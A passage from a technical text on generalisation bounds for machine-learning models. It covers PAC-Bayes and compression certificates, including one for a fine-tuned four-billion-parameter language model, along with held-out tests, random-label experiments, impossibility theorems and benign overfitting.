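For a single model chosen in advance, the training error is unlikely to be far from the risk, and the average of e^(n·kl) over training samples is at most 2√n. Since P does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds when we also average over models drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P is then at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. By a general inequality, the average of any quantity under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. Applying this to n·kl and dividing by n gives the bound. Q may depend on the sample in any way, because only P had to be fixed in advance.

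The description-length bound from the first section is the special case in which Q puts all its probability on a single model h. Then KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), which equals C ln 2 if the prior gives a model with a C-bit description the probability 2^(−C).

A spread-out Q can have a much smaller penalty than a single model. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training moves the weight to 0.5. If the network only works when this weight is accurate to about 0.01, Q needs a standard deviation of 0.01 for it, and the weight adds 4.2 to the penalty. If the network still works with noise as wide as the prior, the weight adds only 0.125. A network with millions of weights can therefore have a modest penalty if few of them need to be accurate.

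The choice of prior matters as much as the theorem. Madras and colleagues took as their prior the probability that a language model assigns to each instruction when it follows a sentence about the task. "Is this hate speech?" is a likely continuation, so its penalty was low, at 17.4. A search for accuracy alone produced a long instruction that listed protected characteristics, with a penalty of 83.3. The long instruction made fewer errors than the short one in training (8.7% against 13.1%) but more on the test comments (14.1% against 11.2%). With the sample size set equal for both, the bound was 95.3% for the long instruction and 46.8% for the short one, so here the penalty led to the correct ranking.

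Madras and colleagues used the looser but more readable form of this inequality, which the first section gave for a fixed rule. When there are no training errors, this form bounds the risk by twice the right side of the inequality above. For a fixed penalty, that bound is of order 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

### From a randomised network to a language model

The modern use of these bounds began with *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017). Dziugaite and Roy trained networks with millions of parameters to sort handwritten digits into two groups, using tens of thousands of examples. They then centred a normal distribution Q on the trained weights and adjusted its mean and variance to make the PAC-Bayes bound as low as they could. The resulting bounds on the error were between 16% and 22%, while the error measured on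 held-out data was below about 3%. The bounds apply to a network that draws new weights from Q for every prediction, not to the original network.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) obtains much closer bounds for a language model with four billion parameters. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to training prompts, a program checks each answer, and training makes correct answers more likely. The base model, Qwen3.5-4B, was fixed beforehand and acts as part of the prior, so the bounds count only the description of what fine-tuning changed.

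The pipeline has three stages. The first trains a teacher, using an adapter that adds matrices of rank 64 to the frozen weight matrices. The bound does not restrict how a model is found, so the teacher can use as many parameters as necessary. The second stage trains a student on answers it generates, with the teacher's probabilities as the training signal for every token. The student's adapter has only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all. The third stage rounds each of these numbers to one of five values and compresses the list.

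Random sampling complicates the union bound because a language model draws each token from probabilities that depend on the model itself, so the randomness in the answers differs from one candidate model to another. Zhu and colleagues draw the noise first, from one fixed distribution, then add it to the model's scores and take the token with the highest total. Each token is still chosen with the probability the model assigns it, but the answer is now a deterministic function of prompt, noise and model, so the union bound applies as usual.

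With m training prompts, k answers per prompt and a student that takes C bits to describe, the guarantee for tasks marked right or wrong is

accuracy on new prompts ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

For example, let C = 100, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and suppose there are enough answers per prompt that 1/√k is negligible. The numerator is 69.3 + 9.2 + 3.7 = 82.2. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.064, a penalty of 6.4 percentage points. If the student answers 70% of the training prompts correctly, its accuracy on new prompts from the same source is at least 63.6%, with 95% confidence.

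The real students need thousands of bits but were trained on far more prompts. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts with 64 answers each, which adds 2.2 points to the penalty. The last column below follows from their formula.

| Task | Training prompts | Description of the student (bits) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
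| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This agrees with their statement that the guarantees are within 6–11% of measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracies are also 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, so at least that much of the improvement carries over to new prompts from the same source.

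The rate is 1/√m, so ten times as many prompts would reduce the main term only by a factor of 3.2. But every term is known, so the bound gives a usable figure for an actual model. The 1/n theorem for very wide networks has a faster rate but an enormous constant, and a universal 1/n rate gives no figure. When the amount of data is fixed, a bound with a known constant can be more useful than one with a faster rate but no known constant.

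### What the language-model certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the compressed student, not to the teacher. A developer may well prefer to deploy the teacher, because the student keeps only 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The teachers' descriptions are on average 14,796 times as long as the students', which would multiply the main term by about 120. For mathematics, this would raise the penalty from about 8 points to more than 900. Even an adapter of rank 1, the smallest of the usual kind, gave only vacuous bounds on this base model.

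The proof also assumes that the base model is independent of the training prompts, which is hard to check. The mathematics problems come from a public collection released in 2024, and the base model dates from February 2026. If its pre-training data included those problems, the student could do better on them than on new problems by more than the penalty allows.

The assumption that prompts are independent can also fail unnoticed. The 2.5 million database questions concern only 16,583 databases, about 150 questions for each. The number of questions is a fair sample size for a bound on new questions about the same databases. For a bound on new databases, the sample size should arguably be the number of databases, and with m = 16,583 the main term rises from about 3 points to 41.

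### Surrogates, features and verified training

Changing a model to make it certifiable is a high price, and several other 2026 approaches try to avoid it. Bazinet and colleagues leave the target model f alone and train a second, simpler model h. Wherever f is wrong and h is right, the two must disagree, so

risk of f ≤ risk of h + probability that f and h disagree.

An ordinary bound for simple models limits the first term. Estimating the second term requires only unlabelled inputs not used in training. An exact binomial calculation converts the disagreement rate observed on those inputs into an upper limit. The target model can have any architecture and be trained in any way.

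For the CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.84%, the upper limit on the error at 99% confidence depended heavily on the surrogate. A compressed surrogate gave 35.1%, of which 20.2 points came from the surrogate's own bound and the rest from disagreement between the surrogate and the network. A PAC-Bayes surrogate gave 28.1%. The lowest limit, 17.4%, came from training a surrogate on a random subset of the data and bounding its error with a held-out test on the remainder.

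The disagreement limit is useful even without a surrogate bound when one model replaces another. Bazinet and colleagues stored each weight of two text classifiers in four bits and showed that, for the better of two methods in each case, the error rate could rise by no more than about 2 percentage points. Neither version had a non-vacuous bound of its own.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, count a language model's internal features instead of its parameters. They use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Each hypothesis in their bound is a choice of P features from the dictionary. The penalty is the square-root formula for a finite class, with the logarithm of the number of possible choices in place of ln|H|.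 Further terms account for the accuracy lost when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and for inputs that need features outside the chosen set.

With 70,000 text sequences of 32 tokens each, the bound for the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B was 13.60 bits per token, against 17.97 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. For the smaller GPT-2, it was 14.84 against 15.62. The measured losses with restricted features were 6.43 and 7.37 bits, respectively. The language model and the autoencoder must be fixed before the evaluation sequences are drawn.

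Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker return to algorithmic stability, but without assuming properties such as convexity or smoothness. A program follows the training run and keeps an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could have reached if up to k training examples had been different. Passing a test example through the network with these intervals gives a range for its loss, and the width of the range bounds how much changing those training examples could change the loss. The method requires only that the intervals stay finite, which the program checks.

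The calculation uses one training set, but stability theory requires an average over all training sets. A concentration argument links the two, and using it makes the bound about 3.9 times larger at 95% confidence with the standard settings. If changing one example alters the loss by at most C/n on every training set, the final bound is of order 1/n. If this effect can grow in proportion to the number of examples already changed, the bound is only of order 1/√n.

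Like the mean-field theorem, this bounds the expected gap. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a much looser bound on the gap of the network actually trained. It multiplies the largest certified change in loss by 1 + √(2n ln(1/δ)), which is about 56 for 500 examples at 95% confidence, and adds a sampling term. They tested mostly small networks, typically with one hidden layer of 16 neurons. These took their inputs from a frozen image or language model and learned from 500 examples. The bounds were far tighter than earlier valid stability bounds, but they loosened as the trained part became deeper, because the intervals widen from layer to layer.

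The table compares the certificates that come with a figure for a particular model.

| Certificate | What it covers | Held-out loss | Certified limit | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Randomised network, two groups of digits | below about 3% | 16–22% | 50% |
| Madras and colleagues | One instruction, yes-or-no task | 11.2% | 46.8% | 50% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, random-subset surrogate | Unmodified image network | 5.8% | 17.4% | 90% |
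| Bazinet and colleagues, compressed surrogate | The same network | 5.8% | 35.1% | 90% |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Gemma-2B, bits per token | 6.4, with restricted features | 13.6 | 18.0 |

### The held-out test as a competitor

All these methods compete with a much simpler one. Set aside some examples before training, and count the finished model's errors on them. The model cannot have adapted to examples it never met, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed rule applies. With 10,000 fresh examples and 95% confidence, the population risk exceeds the measured error by at most

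√(ln(20) / 20,000) = 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points. The margin is the same for a model with ten parameters and one with a trillion. For a model with few errors, an exact binomial calculation is tighter still, and a measured error of 3% gives a limit of about 3.3%. (A test without a single failure is a case of its own.)

Several of the certificates above are weaker than a bound from held-out data. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 training prompts. The same number of fresh prompts would have given a margin of 1.9 points, less than the 2.2 points that their method adds for subsampling alone. The result would also not have been restricted to a compressed student. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement, without using the labels. With the labels, those images would have bounded the target's error at about 6.5% instead of 17.4%. For Gemma-2B,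 a plain Hoeffding bound on the 70,000 sequences is at most about 7.1 bits, roughly half the 13.6 bits obtained from the feature count.

Examples held out for a test can't be used for training, which matters when there are few of them. If Madras and colleagues had held out 80 of 160 labelled comments, the margin at 90% confidence would have been 12 points, and the search would have had only half the data. Labels can also be expensive, and surrogate bounds make more sense where labels are scarce and unlabelled inputs are plentiful.

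A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If a developer tests 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 examples and picks the best, the union bound raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.2 points, which is tolerable. But if the developer keeps adjusting the model in response to the results, the list of candidates depends on the test data, and this correction is no longer enough. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every model at once, so it stays valid however the developer searches. Dziugaite and Roy could therefore minimise their bound directly, and Madras and colleagues could use theirs to choose among instructions.

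These advantages are slight for a developer who has a finished model and can get 10,000 fresh labelled examples. Such a developer has good reason to use a training-set bound only if it explains something.

### Explanation or measurement

Dziugaite and Roy argue that an account of generalisation based on small weights or flat regions of the loss is incomplete until someone derives a non-vacuous bound from it. If a network has the property and the bound on its error is still above 100%, the property does not imply that the network generalises. Their own bound meets this standard for the randomised network. It shows that training found weights surrounded by a large region of almost equally good weights, and that such a property is enough to rule out severe overfitting. They acknowledge that the bound cannot fully explain the network's success, since it limits the error only to 16%, well above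 the observed test error of 3%.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make a similar argument. They concede that Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter bound for a frozen model, but object that it treats the model as a black box, whereas their bound relates generalisation to the compressibility of the model's internal representations.

The reported numbers support this argument less well than claimed. The chosen set for Gemma-2B contains 16,001 of the dictionary's 16,384 features, or 98%, so it is hardly sparse. Most of the penalty of about 6.5 bits comes from a crude formula for counting the possible selections, and an exact count would reduce it to about 2.2 bits. The penalty was also almost the same on random tokens, which the model cannot predict, as on English text (6.48 and 6.49 bits). More fundamentally, a frozen model evaluated on fresh text has no generalisation gap beyond sampling error, so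 there is almost nothing for the penalty to explain. The theorem does not address why Gemma-2B learned so much from its training text without overfitting.

Something similar happens when researchers train a prior on part of the data. The PAC-Bayes surrogate of Bazinet and colleagues learned from 60% or 70% of its training images before the bound applied, and changed so little afterwards that its penalty was only 1.6 nats. The bound on its error, 14.0%, is close to its test error of 11.3% because the remaining images served, in effect, as a test set. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 improved marginally, if at all, after this first phase. Such bounds are valid and fairly tight, but they measure the result of learning that happened while the prior was being trained.

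The reinforcement-learning bounds are more informative, at least about fine-tuning. Each student differs from the base model by less than a kilobyte of information. The mathematics student's 7,726 bits come to less than one-fiftieth of a bit for each of the 456,285 training problems, which is too little to have memorised a useful number of the answers. Since the students keep most of the teachers' accuracy, most of what reinforcement learning achieved must be expressible as a very small change to the base model. This does not show that the teachers themselves don't overfit, and it does not explain the base model's abilities.

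A bound that explains generalisation should vary with it. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jiang and co-authors trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically different settings and compared over 40 complexity measures, many taken from published bounds, with the observed generalisation gaps. Many measures based on the size of the weights correlated poorly with the gap. Bazinet and colleagues cite the study for cases in which the correlation was negative, meaning that the bound tended to be higher for networks that generalised better. Measures related to PAC-Bayes, which reflect how much noise the weights tolerate, did better.

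Dziugaite and colleagues replied later in 2020 that average correlation is too lenient a test. A measure can correlate well with generalisation across thousands of networks and still predict the wrong direction of change when, say, the width or the size of the training set changes. They argued that a measure that explains generalisation should predict correctly under each such change, and every measure they examined failed under at least one kind. Gastpar and colleagues later gave a mathematical reason to expect problems by proving that, in over-parameterised settings, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned model can be tight for every algorithm.

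## Worst-case guarantees and performance on actual data

Like most generalisation bounds, the result of Gastpar and colleagues is about the worst case. The worst case can differ enormously from a test score, which measures one model on data from one source. "Worst case" has four meanings, and the size of the difference depends on which one a theorem covers.

### Four meanings of "worst case"

At δ = 0.05, any rule in the mail filter's class of 2^20 that makes no mistakes on 1,000 messages has a risk of at most 1.7%. This bound holds for all such rules at once and for every distribution of mail, as long as the messages are i.i.d. A uniform convergence theorem limits the difference between training error and risk for every model in a class at once. The mail filter's bound holds for all but the most misleading 5% of samples.

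The bound is not a worst-case guarantee over inputs, because risk is an average over messages. A filter with a risk of 1.7% may mislabel every message from a correspondent who sends 1% of the mail. The proof does not limit where the errors fall, and the other guarantees discussed so far have the same limitation.

| Guarantee | Distributions | Models | Samples | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite class, no training errors | Every one | Every rule that fits | All but a fraction δ | Average |
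| PAC-Bayes bound | Every one | Every posterior Q | All but a fraction δ | Average |
| Held-out test | Every one | Only the tested model | All but a fraction δ | Average |
| Mean-field bound on the expected gap | Those with a finite eighth moment, which enters the constant | Only the exact minimiser | Average | Average |
| Universal rate | Each with its own constant | Only the algorithm's output | Average | Average |

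Uniform stability involves a worst case over inputs because its definition limits the change in loss on any input, but the bounds derived from it limit only an average loss.

Covering unlucky samples increases the bound only slightly, because the failure probability δ usually enters through a logarithm. The bound is pessimistic mostly because it has to hold for every distribution, including those where learning is impossible, and for every model, including those that nobody would train.

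### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing the label of each of its 50,000 training images with one of the ten classes at random, so that the labels had no relation to the images. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The table gives results without any explicit regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting).

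| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

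Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still reached zero training error, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So they learned whatever pattern remained in the data and memorised the random labels.

Suppose a bound on the risk depends only on the class of networks, the sample size, δ and the training error. It must also hold for images with random labels, because these are still drawn i.i.d. from a distribution. Every classifier has a risk of 90% on that distribution, yet training reaches zero error, so a valid bound must be at least 90% when the training error is zero. The network trained on true labels has the same architecture, sample size and training error, so it gets the same bound, although its test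 error is 14.25%. A better proof could not give the two networks different bounds, because everything the bound depends on is the same for both.

The argument also applies to uniform stability. A uniformly γ-stable algorithm has an expected gap of at most γ on every distribution. The gap on random labels is about 90%, so γ must be at least about 0.9. A stability bound with that γ is useless for the true labels too.

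Zhang and colleagues tested whether regularisation confines the network to a much smaller class in practice. With random cropping and weight decay, the small Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on the test images, only about three points more than without them. Weight decay did not stop it from fitting the random labels, though it did stop another network, AlexNet. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training effectively confined the network to a simple class, the gap between training and test error would be small for any labels, so random labels would have to produce a high training error, but Inception's was low.

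The experiment doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the trained network itself. Almost any set of fifty thousand random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits to describe. A network that reproduces all the labels can't have a much shorter description, so its description-length bound on error is at least about ln 10, or 230%. A network trained on true labels may have a far shorter description and therefore a useful bound.

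### A good classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Many researchers responded by deriving bounds from properties of trained networks, such as how far the weights had moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that two such bounds grew with the number of training examples, n, even as the test error fell. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raise the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The weights moved further when the network had more examples to fit. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

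Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem in which even the smallest relevant class gives a nearly vacuous bound. Each input has two parts, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part consists of N independent normal coordinates with variance 32/N each, so its squared length is close to 32. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step, so its weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

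The classifier is correct on an input when its output multiplied by the true label is positive. On a new input, the signal part contributes exactly 4 to this product, and the noise part contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/N), which is about 1 if N = 1,000n. The classifier therefore errs on about 0.004% of new inputs. On a training input, the noise part contributes a further 32, because the weights contain that input's noise, and the product is about 36.

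If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong. But the reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original, because a normal distribution is symmetric.

This rules out a useful uniform-convergence bound. Such a bound may ignore a fraction δ of samples, but it must limit the difference between risk and error for every classifier trained on a remaining sample, with the error measured on any remaining sample. If δ is at most 1/4, at least one pair of original and reversed datasets remains, and the classifier trained on the original has a risk near zero but an error of 100% on the reversed copy. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that, for any small ε, with enough noise coordinates the generalisation gap is at most ε while the tightest uniform-convergence bound is at least 1 − ε.

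However, this difference is harmless, because every classifier in this class has a tiny risk, and the difference arises only because the error on one sample can be much larger than that risk. The construction would not affect a theorem that limited only how far risk can exceed training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but point out that existing techniques control deviations in both directions. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one direction, are nearly vacuous here.

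Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in a trained network. In 1,000 dimensions, they placed one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden neurons on between 4,096 and 65,536 points. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, although the new dataset was as typical as the old one. They conjecture that large networks often learn a boundary that is simple overall but has small irregularities near the training points.

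### Analysing a simpler surrogate

Deleting the noise weights from the linear classifier leaves a simple rule with a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter objected that this does not explain why the original classifier works. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that a surrogate can be part of the explanation if the analysis accounts separately for how it differs from the original. For a trained model h and a surrogate h₀, the gap of h is the sum of

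- the risk of h minus the risk of h₀,
- the gap of h₀, and
- the training error of h₀ minus the training error of h.

Uniform convergence has to control only the second term. In the example above, if h₀ is the classifier without noise weights, the second and third terms are zero. The first is the 0.004%, calculated directly from the normal distribution.

Negrea and colleagues apply the method to linear regression with more features than examples and noisy labels. The learner picks the smallest weight vector that fits the data perfectly. Its risk can approach the noise variance σ², the lowest possible value, yet no class that contains its output with probability above 2/3 has a uniform bound that settles at or below 1.5σ². Their surrogate is the weight vector that the same learner would find if the labels had no noise. The uniform bound for these surrogates tends to zero under conditions on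 the data that Bartlett and co-authors had introduced for the same problem. The first version of the paper claimed this under weaker conditions, but one of its lemmas lacked a hypothesis.

This counters the claim that uniform convergence is no help, but it doesn't yield a certificate, because nobody has the noise-free labels needed to compute the surrogate. The first term also needs a separate argument that relies on knowledge of the data distribution.

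### What the sample and the trained model cannot reveal

Uniform convergence is one way to prove a bound. Gastpar and colleagues asked how accurate a bound could be by any method. They consider an estimator that receives the training set and the trained model and returns a guess at the model's risk. If a tight upper bound existed for every algorithm and every noiseless distribution, it would also be an accurate estimator. For a class of VC dimension d and n ≤ d/2, they prove that no estimator is reliably accurate to within

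(d − n)/(4d),

up to a term that vanishes for large d. This is 1/8 when n = d/2 and approaches 1/4 when d is much larger than n.

The table filter shows why. Suppose that all 2^20 word combinations are equally common, that a coin flip set the correct label of each, and that a learner has 1,000 labelled messages. One algorithm favours the correct table and returns it whenever it fits the sample. Another fills in the unseen entries at random. Both give the estimator the sample and a table that agrees with it, and each sample-table pair is as probable under one algorithm as under the other. But the first table has a risk of zero and the second a risk of about 50%, so any estimate based on the pair must be wrong by about 25 percentage points or more for at least one of them.

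Any estimator must therefore fail at least about half the time for one kind of algorithm or the other. A valid upper bound must fail on the correct table, because it has to be near 50% for the randomly completed tables and is therefore near 50% for the correct one too.

A network that learns well from photographs arguably resembles the algorithm that favours the correct table more than it resembles the random one, although building in the answer may look like cheating. Something about the network's training procedure suits the way people label photographs, but the sample and final weights alone are not enough to establish this. Gastpar and colleagues stress that the inputs in their theorem can be ordinary images, half of them used for training. The difficulty arises because the theorem allows any relation between image and label.

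A held-out test escapes the theorem because it uses examples that the algorithm never saw.

### Knowing the algorithm is not always enough

Gastpar and colleagues prove that an estimator has limits even when it can use information about how the algorithm works. That information might improve the estimates, since it would distinguish the random algorithm from others. But if an algorithm learns one family of tasks well, and samples from a second family often look the same, then on those samples it will produce a model suited to the first family, which will be wrong for the second. The estimator receives the same sample in both cases, so information about the algorithm is not enough to determine which family the task belongs to.

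The main example is parity functions, which take a string of d bits and check whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns one of them has a risk of either 0 or 1/2.

Suppose a learner has n random examples, with n smaller than d, and prefers parities that use only the first n positions. There is about a 29% chance that the first n bits of the inputs are linearly independent modulo 2, in which case exactly one preferred parity fits the labels, whatever they are. If the true function is a preferred parity, the learner returns it and has zero risk. If the true function also uses position n + 1, the learner still returns a preferred parity with no training errors, but its risk is 1/2. The labels are equally random in both cases, so an estimator of the risk cannot distinguish them.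 If both cases are equally likely, every estimator is off by at least 0.25 with a probability of at least half of 29%, or 14%, the figure in the theorem.

With 11 possible labels, the same construction is worse for the estimator, which is off by about 0.45 with a probability above 40%. Simple networks can represent parities, and some specially designed networks provably learn suitable families of parities by gradient descent. It is less clear how much this matters for networks trained on images or text, because that depends on whether they learn families of this kind.

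In the follow-up *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) averaged over a stated family of distributions and looked for conditions under which an algorithm does or does not have tight bounds. The negative result covers sample sizes up to √d/10, which is 102 messages for the table filter. For some family of functions in the class, if an algorithm returns a member of the family whenever one fits the sample, every estimator errs by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. The question remains open for sample sizes between √d and d.

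A tight bound does exist if removing several training examples barely changes the algorithm's loss. In that case, one can leave some examples out, train on the rest, and use the error on the omitted examples as a good estimate for the model trained on everything. More generally, Gastpar and colleagues relate the existence of a tight bound to how much the model's loss still varies once the sample is known. In the parity example, the loss still varies between 0 and 1/2.

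### Stating the assumptions

As Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge, none of these theorems implies that a particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset. They also accept that others may dispute whether their results apply to various published bounds. One could also argue that a bound need not be tight everywhere, since a user can compare it with a test score.

As a remedy, they suggest that anyone who proposes a bound for over-parameterised models should state the distributions or algorithms for which it is supposed to be tight. For example, the PAC-Bayes bound of Dziugaite and Roy gives a useful number for handwritten digits, but it relies on an assumption about the data and the algorithm together, that gradient descent finds a flat region of low loss near its starting point. Once that assumption is explicit, other researchers can investigate when it holds.

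*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) explains why some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose an unknown function f maps each integer from 0 to 18 to an integer in the same range, and the learner knows only that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. For each possible value of f(0), exactly 19^15 functions fit the data. Most people would guess f(x) = x, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taken modulo 19, fits equally well and gives f(0) = 9.

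The class of straight lines modulo 19 and the class of functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b modulo 19 each have 361 members, so any bound based on class size is the same for both. If the true function is f(x) = x, the straight lines can fit a larger sample, but the cubics usually can't. Choosing a small class protects against overfitting, but the learner can't use a theorem about class size to find out which small class will fit. A very large class is more likely to fit but lacks this protection. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that it seems possible to rule out overfitting or underfitting in advance, but not both.

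They add that past experience can't ultimately justify a choice, because learning from past tasks which assumptions work is itself a learning problem. They propose preferring short programs, given all the information already available. This is less of a problem for a certificate, because a user sees the training error before relying on the model. If a small class fits badly, the user may be disappointed but won't be misled into trusting it.

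### Benign overfitting

For linear regression, theorists have worked out which assumptions on the data are sufficient for benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, study the learner that fits noisy labels perfectly with the smallest possible weights. They call overfitting benign when this learner's excess risk still tends to zero.

Suppose the inputs have ten useful directions of variance 1 and p weak directions of variance v, and only the useful ones affect the true label. With n = 1,000 training examples and p much larger than n, the learner can fit the noise by slightly adjusting its weights in many weak directions. A new input has different random values in those directions, so the adjustments nearly cancel in the prediction. The weak directions also act like a penalty on large weights, shrinking the useful weights to about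 n/(n + pv) of their correct size. The table gives approximate results from the standard large-sample formulas.

| Weak directions p | Variance v of each | Training error | Share of the signal's variance missed | Excess risk from noise, relative to noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005% | 100% |

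In the first row, the learner memorises all the noise and predicts almost as well as possible. In the second, the weak directions have so much total variance that the learner also spreads the signal across them and fails to recover most of it. In the third, there are too few weak directions to dilute the noise.

Bartlett and colleagues generalise this to any list of variances v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … and define two effective numbers of directions after the first k:

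r_k = (Σ v_i) / v_(k+1) and R_k = (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i²,

where the sums run over i > k. If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both equal the number of those directions. Let k* be the first k at which r_k reaches a constant multiple of n. The excess risk caused by noise is then, up to constants, σ²(k*/n + n/R_(k*)), and a matching lower bound shows that this is the right order. In the first row of the table k* is 10 and R is a million, which gives 0.01 + 0.001, or 1.1%. A separate term for the signal is small if r₀ is much smaller than n.

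Under these conditions, the bound on the excess risk can be of order ln(n)/n, which is close to 1/n. This happens if the variances of the useful directions fall exponentially, the number of weak directions grows at least as fast as n², and the total variance of the weak directions stays fixed. The model must have far more parameters than examples so that the extra parameters can absorb the noise.

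The assumptions are demanding, though. With infinitely many directions and a fixed list of variances of the form k^(−α) · (ln(k + 1))^(−β), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. The range of variances that allow benign overfitting is much wider if the number of directions is finite and grows faster than n. The theorem also assumes that the inputs have independent components after rescaling, and that a linear rule gives the correct average label for every input. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that if no linear rule does so, the learner's excess risk generally does not tend to zero.

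Where overfitting is harmful, the choice of algorithm may still let a model generalise. In *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) prove that for variances of k^(−α) with α > 1, which are not benign, gradient descent generalises if it stops early enough. They also trained an image network on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels corrupted. Its test error was 19.9% at the end of training but had been as low as 2.88% earlier. Both the data and the stopping time therefore affect whether the model generalises, and a bound that omits either may be far from the actual error.

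### Reading a bound next to a test score

A bound of 90% is consistent with a measured error of 14.25%, because an upper limit is correct whenever the risk lies below it. Refuting the bound would require finding risks above it more often than δ allows, which good performance can't show. The network trained on random labels has a true risk of 90%, and a bound that doesn't depend on the labels has to cover that case too.

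The network's score on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, with the held-out margin of 1.2 points, also guarantees a risk below about 15.5%, provided nobody used those images to choose the network. This is the better limit for anyone using that network on images from the same source. It doesn't apply to a network of the same design trained on different labels, which could be unlearnable.

A loose bound also does not show that a model will fail. Showing that would require a lower bound on the particular model's risk, and the impossibility theorems above show only that some distributions or algorithms lead to high risk. The models in the first two rows of the regression table have the same number of parameters, sample size and training error. A bound computed from these alone would be identical for both, although one model is nearly perfect and the other misses most of the signal.

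## Failures too rare for n examples to reveal

The errors discussed so far were common enough for an ordinary test to find. Other failures matter even if they happen once in a million uses, and a test set may contain none of them. Finding no failures in n examples limits the failure rate only to order 1/n, and a better analysis of the same results cannot lower that limit by much.

### A test without a single failure

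Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester runs it on n independent inputs from the distribution on which people will use it. The model passes every test with probability (1 − p)^n. If that probability is below 5%, a clean result would take considerable luck, so at 95% confidence the tester can rule out such a p. The largest p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, the exact limit is 0.2991% and the approximation gives 0.3%. This is the survival argument for a class with one rule, so ln|H| is zero and only ln(1/δ) remains.

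The limit rises slowly as the required confidence increases. It is 4.6/n at 99% confidence, and 13.8/n if the tester accepts only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Making the limit ten times smaller, however, takes ten times as many clean tests. A single failure among the n tests raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n.

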